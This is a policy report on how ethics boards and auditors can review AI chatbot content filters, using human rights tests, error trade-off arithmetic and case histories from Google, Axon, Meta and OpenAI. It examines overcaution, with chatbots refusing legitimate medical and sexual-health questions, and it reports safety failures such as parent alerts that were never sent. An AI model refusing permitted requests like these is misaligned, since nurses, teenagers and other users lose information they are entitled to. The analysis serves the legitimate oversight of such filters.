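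The letter also describes giving researchers a template with specific questions, because few have training in ethics. Panel members try to coach researchers rather than just judge them, and have found it more useful to ask about a technology in a particular setting than in general. This applies to filters too, since a rule against discussing medicine doses might suit a children's homework app but be absurd in a hospital.

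Some risks also need attention after the first approval. One team was building an algorithm to predict which new chemicals would be toxic, and someone could use it to design poisons. The ESR panel asked for stronger precautions. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the ESR, which began developing a framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine.

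### Testing a filter rule against human rights law

The ESR's questions concern a whole project. For a single rule about what a chatbot may write, a board can borrow the test that human rights law applies to government restrictions on speech. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) explains the test, which comes from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It has three parts:

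- **Legality.** The restriction must be in a law that the public can read. The law must be precise enough for people to know what it forbids, and must not leave officials free to restrict whatever they like.
- **Legitimate aim.** The restriction must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
- **Necessity and proportionality.** The restriction must work, interfere with speech as little as possible while still working, and do no more damage than the aim justifies.

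A hypothetical chatbot rule against "unsafe medical content" would fail on legality because a nurse could not tell which questions it covered, and two labellers might apply it in opposite ways. The company could replace it with a published rule that the chatbot never states the maximum safe dose of a medicine. This rule is clear and has a legitimate aim, which is to prevent overdoses.

The new rule would probably still fail on necessity. It stops nurses and worried parents from getting an answer, while someone planning an overdose can often read the dose on the packet. The chatbot could instead give the dose with a warning, and offer help when the conversation suggests the user may be in danger. Under the Committee's standard, a government must show a "direct and immediate connection" between the speech and the threat. A board could likewise ask the company for evidence that stating doses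 leads to overdoses.

Other rules are easier to judge. A ban on flyers that criticise a king has no legitimate aim if its only purpose is to spare him criticism, because the Committee considers even heads of state legitimately open to criticism. A narrow ban on step-by-step instructions for making a biological weapon would have a legitimate aim and would probably be proportionate. The board would still need to check whether the classifier applied the ban narrowly, since a classifier that blocked students' questions about viruses would restrict much more than the written rule does.

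International human rights law binds governments, not companies. For companies, the Oversight Board relies on the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. These say that companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, though no court can enforce it directly. ECNL (2025), a European legal organisation, points out that governments also have a duty to protect people from undue interference by private companies.

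It is also unclear how the test applies to a private conversation with a machine. *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (Aswad, 2026) argues that people's right to seek and receive information covers AI outputs, even if the AI has no rights of its own. But a refusal is much milder than a prison sentence, and users can often try another chatbot. A board can therefore reasonably accept weaker evidence for a filter than a court would require for a criminal law, at least while users have real alternatives.

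Companies also filter for reasons that are not on the legal list, such as preventing competitors from copying a model. A homework-only app does not violate anyone's rights by declining to write a protest flyer. The test is therefore most useful for general-purpose chatbots. Even for those, a board should respond to a failed part of the test by demanding a better justification rather than issuing an automatic veto.

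Published rules often do badly on legality. In February 2024, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt found chatbot companies' rules on hate speech too vague, partly because they did not specify which groups they protected. Their think tank, The Future of Free Speech (2025), later gave eight companies' terms and policies scores out of 16. Grok's developer, xAI, got 11, and no other company got more than 7. The think tank campaigns for free expression, so it may be stricter about restrictions than a board would be, but any board would struggle to review an unclear rule.

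### Questions to ask about a filter

The ESR's experience and the human rights test suggest what a board should ask about any filter. The board also needs evidence for each answer, since a company could easily give reassuring ones.

| Subject | Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and author | What harm should the rule prevent, and who wrote it? | The written rule, the names of those who approved it, any government request |
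| Misses | What harmful content gets through, and how much damage could it do? | Prompt panel results, adversarial testing, incident reports |
| False blocks | Which legitimate requests does the filter stop, and what do people lose? | A random sample of blocked requests, complaints |
| Groups and languages | Who suffers most from each kind of error? | Separate error rates, with the number of tests behind each |
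| Notice and appeal | Do users know that a filter intervened, and can they get a mistake corrected? | The wording of notices, response times, the share of appeals that succeed |
| Privacy of logs | Who can read stored conversations, and when does the company delete them? | Access records, deletion rules, what users agreed to |
| Human labellers | Do the people who read disturbing material get fair pay and proper support? | Contracts, daily workloads, confidential interviews |
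| New review | What would make the board reconsider its approval? | Agreed limits on error rates, a list of changes that require notice |

Boards need to look at both kinds of error because a company can do well on one and badly on the other. In October 2025 The Future of Free Speech ranked Grok 4 first of eight models for "free-speech culture". Three months later, people were using Grok to make sexualised images of strangers. The ranking covered only text and was not designed to measure misses, so a board that relied on it would have had a very incomplete picture of the company's filters.

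To measure error rates in languages that appear in few requests, an auditor has to draw a separate sample for each language and find people who can read it. If one request in a thousand is in Khmer, a random sample of 10,000 requests will contain only about ten in Khmer, far too few to estimate a false-block rate of a few percent.

How long an appeal takes matters as much as whether one exists. The Future of Free Speech found that several companies explain refusals and let users appeal when they lose their accounts. Neither would help a nurse much if she needed to know a dose within minutes. A board might therefore require a notice that a filter stopped her question, so that she knows to look elsewhere. It might also require a button for reporting the mistake, so that the company can correct the filter for later users. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions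 in AI* connects legality with notice and transparency.

A review board should also consider users' privacy, which can conflict with auditing. An auditor needs stored conversations to find what the filter blocked by mistake, but a list of everyone whose question about abortion triggered the filter could endanger those people if the police demanded it. A board could approve a short storage period and let auditors read a sample with names removed, although people sometimes identify themselves in what they write.

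Human labellers rate the answers that teach a model when to refuse, and The Future of Free Speech notes that companies rarely disclose what they tell these workers to look for. Bernstein and colleagues say that contractors who produce data for AI are often underpaid. According to the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), using language models to moderate social media could spare human reviewers some of the psychological harm. But a company that stopped using people altogether would lose its main way of finding out when the models were wrong.

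### Choosing between two filters

The answers to these questions do not determine the decision. For example, a company might have to choose between two filters for a service that receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Filter A catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, while Filter B catches 95% and wrongly blocks 2%.

| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Misses | False blocks |
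|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 100 | 9,990 |
| B | 950 | 50 | 19,980 |

Filter B catches 50 more harmful requests and blocks 9,990 more legitimate ones, so each extra catch costs about 200 false blocks. If the average miss does an amount of harm *M* and the average false block does an amount *F*, B is better when

50*M* > 9,990*F*

or, in other words, when a miss is more than about 200 times as bad as a false block. Comparing the filters by accuracy would hide this choice. A is right 99% of the time and B 98%, but that comparison treats both errors as equally bad.

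A is clearly better for rude poems, but scam messages are harder to judge. Suppose one in 100 scam messages that a filter misses leads to a $500 theft that would not otherwise have happened. The average miss costs $5. If a false block wastes a minute of someone's time, worth perhaps 25 cents, a miss is only 20 times as bad as a false block, and the board should choose A. But if one missed message in five led to such a theft, a miss would be 400 times as bad, and B would be the better choice.

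With biological weapons, the harm could be so large that B is better even if disaster is very unlikely. Suppose one miss in a billion leads to an attack that kills 100,000 people, each of whom would have lived another 40 years. The average loss per miss is then about 35 hours of life, compared with about 3.3 hours for 200 wasted minutes. If only one miss in 100 billion led to such an attack, A would be better. Nobody can measure such probabilities, so the board would have to decide how to act on a guess.

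Some false blocks do more serious harm. If one in 1,000 prevents somebody from getting urgent medical information, B causes about ten more such cases per million requests. Whether that harm outweighs the benefit of the 50 extra catches depends on what those 50 requests were for.

The figure of 200 is uncertain. If an auditor had tested each filter on a separate set of 300 harmful requests, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between their catch rates would run from about 0.8 to 9.2 percentage points. The number of false blocks per extra catch could then be anywhere from about 110 to more than 1,200. This number also depends on how common harmful requests are. If only 100 of the million requests were harmful, the same two filters would give about 2,000 false blocks per extra catch.

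A filter can also be unfair in ways that totals don't show. If half of B's extra false blocks affected a group that sends 5% of the requests, that group's false-block rate would rise from 1% to about 11%, compared with about 1.5% for everyone else. A board might reject B for that reason alone, even if it did more good than harm overall.

Before choosing, the board should ask whether A and B are the only options, as the necessity part of the human rights test requires. The company could use B for questions about biology and A for everything else. It could also send the requests that only B blocks (10,040, assuming B blocks everything A does) to a slower, more careful check. If that check kept 90% of the harmful requests blocked and released 80% of the legitimate ones, the company would block 45 more harmful requests than with A alone and about 2,000 more legitimate ones, or roughly 44 legitimate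 requests for each additional harmful one.

Board members may still disagree about whether many small inconveniences can together be as bad as one serious injury, or whether someone who asks a legitimate question has a right to an answer that the company should not override to protect other people. They also have to decide how much weight to give people who never use the chatbot but could be harmed by someone who does. Better measurements will not settle these questions, so the board should record its reasons and any dissent.

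The board should also state how many false blocks it will accept for each additional harmful case caught. For example, it might accept up to 50 for scams and many thousands for biological weapons. The figures would be rough, but engineers could apply them to later changes. They would also address the complaint from Stanford's researchers, who had wanted to know how much each problem mattered.

### Reviewing every change or reviewing the policy

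One argument for reviewing each major change is that a single update may have a large effect. Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters three times in about two months in the summer of 2026, and a board that met once a year would have considered only the final result. Reviewing a change before release can also prevent harm that a later audit could only discover.

IRBs already have a way to keep such reviews manageable. Under the Common Rule, the chair or an experienced member can approve a minor change to a study without a full meeting, but only the full board can reject one. Riskier studies also get a new review at least once a year. A filter board could copy this arrangement, letting one member approve a small correction to a classifier but sending a new category of forbidden content to the full board.

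Volume is the main difficulty. The ESR has averaged a little over 30 proposals a year, and Magnus says its biggest challenge is making the process work for 400 or 4,000. A company that adjusted five products every week would make 260 changes a year. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that staff could screen out about half of the proposals before the faculty panel saw them, which would still leave 130. Members with that many cases would probably start approving them without much thought.

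Alternatively, the board can approve the policy, including the trade-off it will accept between misses and false blocks, and auditors can check a sample of the resulting decisions. This needs fewer meetings and uses evidence of what the filter did rather than predictions. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, make a similar case for research on people. They argue that advance approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers, but they want retrospective review to complement it rather than replace it.

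If a board reviews only the policy, a bad change may already have harmed someone by the time an auditor samples it. A sample can also miss a rare but serious fault. If an update wrongly blocked one request in 10,000, an auditor who read 1,000 random decisions would have about a 90% chance of seeing none of those errors.

For content filters, a board should probably review the policy and audit samples by default, and require a full review in advance for a few kinds of change. These could include a new forbidden subject, a government request, or a classifier that exceeds the agreed error limits for any group in testing. The list should include changes that loosen a filter as well as those that tighten it. No study has compared these approaches for filters, so the board should expect to revise the list.

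Emergencies need a separate rule, because a company that learns of a jailbreak exposing dangerous information cannot wait for the board's next meeting. The board could let the company tighten its filter at once, provided the change expires after, say, 14 days unless the board approves it. Without an expiry date, a temporary block on students' questions about viruses could easily become permanent.

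## What happened to the boards that companies set up

Most ethics boards at technology companies could only give advice. Google closed an outside AI council about a week after announcing it in 2019. At Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, nine of the eleven board members resigned in 2022. Meta's Oversight Board has lasted longer and can overrule Meta on individual posts. The case closest to a content filter is at OpenAI, where all eight members of an advisory council reportedly opposed letting ChatGPT write erotica. OpenAI shelved the plan about two months later, but staff and investors had objected too, and outsiders cannot tell how much the council's opposition mattered.

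### Five choices in designing a board

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of a board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal form, its members, how it makes decisions and what resources it has. They judge the options mainly by how well each would reduce threats to people's lives and safety, so they pay little attention to false blocks. However, the same choices affect both kinds of error.

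A board could advise the company's directors, oversee the release of models and research, or review how the company manages risk. It could also interpret the company's ethics principles, give whistleblowers someone to turn to, or help assess particular risks. Assessing the risks of a content filter might include trying to get past it or commissioning an outside audit. But a board that meets a few times a year will catch few mistakes, and Schuett and colleagues warn that involving it in risk assessment could backfire if the company's own teams become less careful because they expect the board to catch their errors.

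Who sits on a board affects which problems it notices. Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal knowledge, and they want members to represent groups that technology has often harmed. They also think a board is more independent if it chooses its own new members, since a company that fills every vacancy can gradually change the board's direction.

Voting rules can decide a case too. Suppose a ten-member board needs seven votes to act. If three members miss a meeting, one dissenter can block any decision. If the company needs the board's approval to loosen a filter, the deadlock keeps the filter as it is. But if the company can go ahead unless the board votes to stop it, the same deadlock lets the change through.

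A board can usually make legally binding decisions only if it is a separate organisation that has a contract with the company. Even then, the company could ignore a decision and accept the legal consequences. Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to give up this much control, and in 2023 they knew of only one ethics board with binding power, Meta's.

Legal form also affects what a board can find out. An internal board's members are employees, so they know how the company works and whom to ask. If engineers are about to loosen a self-harm classifier, an internal board may hear about it weeks before the release. But managers can disband the board at any time, and members who object too often may damage their careers. An external board can criticise the company more freely, but it depends largely on what the company chooses to share. The company could leave out bad news or bury it in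 a long document, and the board might first learn of the looser classifier from press reports.

A company can reduce this trade-off. Some members of an external board could attend project meetings, or the company could pay for several years of the board's work in advance so that it can't easily threaten to withhold funding. Schuett and colleagues think the most objective information will probably come from internal auditors and outside assurance firms. An external board that oversees a filter should therefore receive the auditor's full report directly, rather than the company's summary of it.

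### Google and Axon

The four boards below differed in size, workload and power. The figures for the first three come from Schuett and colleagues and date from 2023 or earlier.

| Board | Members | Expected work | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council | 8 | Four meetings a year | Advice |
| Axon's AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board | 11 | Two meetings a year, with contact in between | Advice |
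| Meta's Oversight Board | 22 | Part-time work all year | Binding rulings on individual posts, advice on policy |
| OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | 8 | Regular check-ins and recurring meetings | Advice |

Google's council would have seen only what Google chose to show it, and would have had no power to stop anything. It planned to publish a summary of its discussions, which would have given it some influence through publicity. But two of the eight members were controversial, and employees petitioned Google to remove them. Another member, the economist Alessandro Acquisti, announced his resignation on Twitter. Google then closed the council.

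The council never had time to influence a product, so its failure is better evidence about how to choose members than about whether outside advice works. Employees, who had no formal role in the council, had more effect on Google than the council did. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee with enough time and expertise choose the first members. That would help, but a board that reviews filters on political speech also needs members who disagree about politics, and some of them will be unpopular with the staff.

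Axon's board worked for about three years and published two annual reports. The Policing Project, an outside group, provided staff support and research. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting. The board's advice sometimes had an effect. In 2019 it recommended against putting face recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell the technology for the time being.

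In June 2022, after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced plans for drones armed with Tasers that could be stationed in schools. According to Schuett and colleagues, it had not consulted the board. The board could not stop the plan, and its members learned of it too late to give advice. Nine of them resigned publicly. Axon paused the project as they were leaving, though the wide public criticism of the plan might have been enough to make it do so.

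The resignations may have helped to stop one product, but they also removed most of the people who might have objected to the next. Axon announced a replacement later that year, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products. A board could avoid Axon's main problem, even without a veto, if the company had to consult it before announcing certain kinds of product.

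### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta pays into the Oversight Board's trust several years in advance, and the trust funds a separate company that contracts with the members. Schuett and colleagues give the Board's budget as $20 million a year, which is more than 100 times what Axon would have paid its eleven members for a year with two meetings. Members serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice, and a committee of existing members proposes new members. These rules protect members from losing their places over an unpopular ruling. However, Meta appointed the trustees, and the Board will eventually need more money.

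In an individual case, the members can examine the post and Meta's published rules, but they rely on Meta to explain what happened inside the company. They can order Meta to restore or remove the post, but one ruling has little direct effect. A similar board for chatbots could order a company to answer one nurse's question about a painkiller, and the filter might still refuse the next nurse who asked.

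The Board can have a wider effect through its policy recommendations. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) counts 326 recommendations that the company had responded to by the end of 2025, or about 65 a year. A response can be a refusal, so this figure does not show how many recommendations Meta carried out.

Specific changes are better evidence. For example, Meta followed the Board's advice to improve its notices to users about government requests. According to Turner, the share of removals that came with a notice rose over one year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. These figures are Meta's own, and it is hard to tell how large the improvements were without the starting rates, since a 9% rise from 50% could mean 54.5% or 59%. But outsiders can check whether users receive the notices, which they cannot do with a general promise to take advice seriously.

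How Meta frames a question also limits the Board's influence. Meta wants to expand Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts, to more countries. The Board agreed to advise Meta on which factors to consider in the expansion and how to weigh them. That advice may well improve the expansion, but Meta decides whether to expand.

The Board has expanded its work to include its first review of how Meta disables accounts and its first ruling on an AI-altered video of a celebrity endorsing a product. It also looked beyond Meta by studying refusals by ten language models, but it cannot require the other companies to respond.

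### OpenAI's advisers and the erotic mode

OpenAI introduced its council on October 14, 2025, in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). The members would advise the company, ask questions and help define what healthy use of AI looks like. Some had already helped OpenAI decide which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents. The company wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make", and did not promise the council access to internal documents or a right to publish its advice.

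OpenAI chose members for its wellness council who mostly study mental health, young people or the psychology of technology. *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* criticised the lack of a suicide prevention expert and reported that the council had met only once, to introduce the advisers to the teams they would work with.

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. He had not warned his employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Altman wanted to "treat adult users like adults" and told critics that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world", Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*. On this view, ChatGPT makes a false block whenever it refuses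 to write an erotic story for an adult. Altman also suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue.

OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, having already told members that it intended to go ahead despite their concerns. All eight objected, warning that people could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way to get access. One member mentioned users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder describes a unanimous vote, while Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes a unanimous warning. Both rely on the same Wall Street Journal report, and a vote would not have bound OpenAI.

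Eight experts with similar backgrounds are likely to notice the same dangers, so their unanimity is weaker evidence than agreement among eight people from different fields. They were well placed to judge the risk of dependence, but probably less so to judge what adults lose when a chatbot refuses to write about sex. A board that also included a novelist or a free-speech lawyer might have looked for a compromise, such as having ChatGPT write erotic fiction but decline to play the user's lover. That would reduce the risk of emotional attachment, though it would do little to keep minors out.

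The plan depended on a second filter, which would estimate users' ages and keep minors away from the erotica. At one point it classified about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million teenagers used ChatGPT each week, so up to 12 million of them could have had access, although many would never have asked for erotica. If OpenAI had cut the error rate to 1%, about a million could still have had access.

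The system could also have mistaken adults for minors. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so roughly 800 million were adults. For every 1% of adults misclassified, about 8 million people would have been refused or had to prove their age. None of the reports gives this error rate, and OpenAI could probably have lowered the 12% figure immediately by letting the system mistake more adults for minors.

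The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives a slightly different error rate, about 10%, and applies it to all users rather than only minors. If the rate does apply to everyone, the system misjudged about 90 million people, most of whom could have been adults. A board should ask which group an error rate describes before deciding whether it is acceptable.

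OpenAI told the Journal that its age prediction met industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof. Both statements may be true, but they do not address the council's objection. An error rate that is acceptable for choosing which study tools to offer could be much too high for deciding who can access erotica.

OpenAI's engineers had trained their models to avoid sexual material, and they also found it harder than expected to make the models produce it reliably. When they used training data that included sexual content, the models also wrote about incest and bestiality, which the engineers found difficult to filter out. The company was struggling to permit erotica while blocking scenes of sexual abuse. It is much easier for a filter to refuse all explicit material, though this produces more false blocks. OpenAI planned to launch with text only, without erotic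 images, voice or video.

### Why OpenAI shelved the plan

OpenAI scheduled the erotic mode for December 2025, then for the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again to work on things that mattered to more users. On March 25 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. OpenAI told the newspaper that it would first study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments.

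That explanation closely matches the council's main concern and is the best evidence that the advisers had some effect. But OpenAI had heard that concern in January and kept working on the erotic mode for another two months. Several other things could have changed its mind during that time.

Employees had warned that the mode could lead to compulsive use, draw people towards more extreme content and crowd out real relationships. Some also doubted that it fitted OpenAI's mission of building AI that benefits humanity. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president of product policy, also opposed the mode. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that OpenAI dismissed her in January over an allegation that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. TechSpot cites reports that the dismissal was not due to any issues she had raised. Because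 the two sides dispute the facts, the dismissal is poor evidence that OpenAI punished anyone for opposing the plan.

Some investors had a different objection and asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside". The Next Web suggests that this may have been decisive, while heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* attributes the decision to both the investors and resistance inside the company. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* reports that the scandal over Grok's sexualised images had alarmed investors. OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it had just told investors that these lawsuits were among the main risks to its business.

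The company was cutting back elsewhere too. In the same week, it announced the end of its video app, Sora, and it wanted to concentrate on tools for work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, people inside OpenAI had already discussed dropping the erotic mode completely. The company might therefore have shelved the plan even if the council had approved.

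Dividing the credit for the decision between the council, employees and investors would be guesswork. All of this happened within about three months and led to a single decision, so there is no similar case without the council's objections for comparison. The causes also influenced one another. Employees and investors may have become more worried after reading about a "sexy suicide coach" in the press, in which case the council's warning worked partly through them. Or the council may have repeated worries that employees had raised first.

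The council's unanimous opposition in January did not persuade OpenAI to stop. If the age check had worked well and investors had liked the idea, the company would probably have launched the mode over its advisers' objections. The council's influence on the March decision is less clear, but OpenAI's internal records could help establish it. Its influence was probably substantial if the papers that managers read before the decision quoted it at length, and probably not if they covered only costs and lawsuits.

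### What has happened since

By early September 2026, ChatGPT still restricted erotic content and the erotic mode had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The advisers have so far got the result they wanted, but adults are still waiting for the looser filter they were promised a year ago, and OpenAI has not said when it will finish the research it says it needs.

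The council has also worked on less contentious features. OpenAI credits it, along with a network of more than 260 doctors, with helping to develop Trusted Contact, which lets an adult choose someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user may need support. In OpenAI's announcement, council member Munmun De Choudhury calls it "a step forward to human empowerment". The advisers do seem to have contributed to the feature, but it did not require OpenAI to give up anything it badly wanted.

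In August OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for people under 18. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), this version should block romantic and sexual roleplay, and should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. These rules address the dangers the council raised in January. OpenAI credits "experts" for their guidance without naming the council, so it may have followed the council's advice, or many specialists in child development may recommend the same things.

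The Youth AI Safety Institute then tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the new version came out. In October, its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. ChatGPT still consistently refused explicit sexual roleplay, but other protections failed, and some had become worse. Testers wrote openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert.

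Members of the council had advised OpenAI on how to notify parents, and their feedback shaped the tone of the messages. But the alerts don't help if the system never sends them, and an advisory board that approved a good design may never find out that it doesn't work. This is a strong reason to give the board regular audit results as well as presentations from the product team.

### Do these boards restrain companies or flatter them?

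Critics of company ethics boards call them "ethics washing", meaning that the company gains a reputation for responsibility without changing what it does. Schuett and colleagues use the term for ethics principles that serve mainly as publicity, and they note that famous board members can add "glamor" in the same way. OpenAI's announcements on October 14, 2025 fit this criticism well. The company introduced a council of eight respected advisers on well-being, and hours later its chief executive announced a risky product that the new council had had little chance to consider.

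This criticism may not apply to every board. Schuett and colleagues note that a board without legal power can still publish its advice, and its members can threaten to resign. Employees may then protest or leave, and shareholders may pressure the directors. A company that has advertised its advisers' good judgement also looks worse when they object, so the reputation it hoped to gain gives the board some power over it, roughly as happened at Axon.

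Publicity works only if people find out what the board advised. Most people learned of the OpenAI council's objections from the Journal, about two months after the council raised them. If nobody had told the newspaper, OpenAI could have launched the erotic mode while its website still listed eight experts on well-being, and readers would have had no reason to suspect that all eight opposed the mode.

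OpenAI later began working with a group that is set up differently. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, which OpenAI announced in September 2026, advises on how to release mathematical results that AI finds. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026), its nine members are unpaid, work through an independent research institute in Princeton and plan to publish their recommendations. They will advise any AI company that asks. The group cannot stop a release either, but OpenAI could not easily hide a disagreement with it. A council on filters could work the same way.

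This openness may lead a company to tell a board less, if the company expects newspapers to report every discussion. The board could instead publish its advice after the company has decided, leaving out any details that would help people get past a filter. Unpaid members may also have less time to read audit reports, and serving without pay is easier for people with secure jobs.

A threat to resign works only while the company values the board's good name, and members can carry it out only once. It also works best against something dramatic. Nine people might resign over armed drones in schools, but few would leave because a classifier's false-block rate had risen from 1% to 2%, even if that meant millions more wrongly refused requests. For gradual changes, a board needs the right to see error rates regularly and publish its opinion of them.

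One way to judge whether a board restrains its company is to look for a decision where the board's advice cost the company money or delayed something it wanted. Axon's agreement not to sell face recognition meets this test better than OpenAI's work on the wording of alerts. A board that has worked for several years without such a decision probably does little to restrain its company, though a single one does not make a board effective.

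### The boards that nobody hears about

These four boards are well known partly because something dramatic happened to three of them. Suppose 100 companies have ethics boards and ten collapse in public. If reporters cover nine of those ten but only five of the other 90, a reader will know of 14 boards and think that nearly two-thirds of ethics boards collapse, when the true share is one in ten.

Some of the quieter boards may attract little press coverage because they persuade engineers to fix problems before release, and others because they meet twice a year and approve everything. Companies publicise their own boards' successes. DeepMind has credited its internal review committee with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, but outsiders cannot see how often the committee objected to a project and was overruled.

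The famous boards are also a poor guide to content filters. Google's council closed before it could do much, Axon's board dealt mainly with police equipment, and Meta's board reviews people's posts. Only the OpenAI case concerned what a chatbot may say, and it involved a proposal to loosen a filter. None of the four shows how a company would respond if its advisers said a filter was too strict.

A better study would start with a complete list of boards, or with one board that publishes all its work. West Midlands Police in England has a data ethics committee that advises on the force's algorithms and publishes its minutes. A researcher could record what the committee recommended on every project it considered, then check whether the next version of the project followed the advice. The count should include projects the committee approved without changes, since leaving them out would make the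 committee look more influential than it is. The count would still miss any project that police analysts dropped or rewrote because they expected the committee to object.

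## How technologists, lawyers, ethicists and social scientists divide the work

Auditors and ethics boards depend on people with different training. Suppose a company hires an outside team to find out whether its chatbot wrongly blocks health information for teenagers. An engineer can count refusals, but a doctor has to judge which questions deserved an answer. A lawyer has to check whether the team may legally pose as teenagers, and a social scientist can find out what teenagers ask. But agreement among several professions does not guarantee a good result. At Meta, lawyers, policy staff, engineers and the chief ethicist reportedly approved a rulebook that let chatbots have romantic conversations with children.

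### One audit, stage by stage

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) recommends a responsibility assignment matrix, a project management tool that lists what each person does at each stage. The table shows one reasonable way to apply it to the teenage health audit, though nobody has tested this arrangement against others. The lead auditor runs the outside team, and the policy owner is the company executive who answers for what the chatbot may tell teenagers.

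| Stage | Who leads | Who checks | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the standard | Ethicist, with a doctor who treats teenagers | Lawyer, a group of teenagers | Ethics review board |
| Sampling | Social scientist | Statistician | Lead auditor |
| Testing | Engineer | Lawyer | Lead auditor |
| Labelling | Two doctors, working separately | Social scientist | A third doctor, where the two disagree |
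| Interpreting | Statistician | Ethicist, social scientist | Lead auditor |
| Deciding what to change | Policy owner's staff | Lawyer, ethicist, child safety specialist | Policy owner |
| Following up | Engineer | Social scientist | Lead auditor |

The standard determines what counts as an error. According to TechBriefly's *Meta updates AI chatbot guidelines for child safety* (2025), Meta's revised rules forbid its chatbots to give minors advice about intimacy. If a 15-year-old asks how to use a condom, a refusal may be correct under such a rule, but it is a false block if the standard is that teenagers should get the answers a school nurse would give. The ethicist can set out what each standard protects, and the lawyer can explain whether local law requires either one.

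Engineers who write the test questions themselves will probably phrase them as adults would. A social scientist could instead collect questions from anonymous boxes in schools and clinics, including slang that a classifier may misread. A statistician would check that the sample of, say, 400 questions includes enough on each important topic.

The engineer then sends every question from both an adult's account and a 15-year-old's account, since an API request with no age attached might not trigger the filter for minors. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) describes reports of a similar test, in which Meta's contractors used fake teen accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot characters. A fake age may break a service's terms of use, so the lawyer should get written permission before the engineer begins. Suppose the chatbot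 refuses 12 questions from the adult's account and 60 from the teenager's.

The two doctors label all 400 questions without seeing how the chatbot responded. Suppose they agree that 360 are suitable for a teenager and that 20, such as requests for ways to hide an eating disorder, are not. They disagree about the other 20. The chatbot refused 60 questions from the teenager's account, of which 36 were suitable, 16 were unsuitable and 8 were disputed.

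The false-block rate is 11.6% (44 out of 380) if the third doctor rules that all 20 disputed questions are suitable, and 10% (36 out of 360) if the doctor rules that none are. The miss rate changes much more, from 20% (4 out of 20) to 40% (16 out of 40). An audit report that gave only the final rates would hide how much they depended on one person's judgement.

Suppose 30 of the 36 undisputed false blocks concern sex or contraception, and the company's rule against intimacy advice required all 30. An engineer who accepted the rule would report only six errors. Retraining the classifier might fix those six, but the policy owner would have to change the rule to fix the other 30. The engineer would then rerun the old questions, add some new ones, and check that the chatbot had not also become more willing to help someone hide an eating disorder. The social scientist would ask teenagers whether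 the new answers were useful.

### What each profession contributes and misses

Technologists contribute measurement, and most audits seem to rely on it heavily. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed 152 people connected with algorithm audits, 56 of whom had taken part in one. They also held ten interviews, mostly with heads of audit firms and internal auditors. More than three-quarters of the auditors who answered said they assessed a system's accuracy and fairness, but only about half looked at whether people could report harm or appeal a decision.

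*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 390 audit tools and draws on interviews with 35 practitioners, including engineers, lawyers, journalists, policy staff and academics. More than 115 of the tools analyse performance, while only two help auditors communicate their results to a wider audience. The catalogue covers what people have built and advertised rather than what auditors use, and many of the interviewees had adapted tools or built their own.

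A technologist can measure something precisely and still be measuring the wrong thing. Reid Blackman, who runs an ethics consultancy, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that a system can't meet every mathematical definition of fairness at once, so someone has to make an ethical choice among them. For example, a filter that blocks health questions equally often for boys and girls might still block far more of the questions that matter most to girls.

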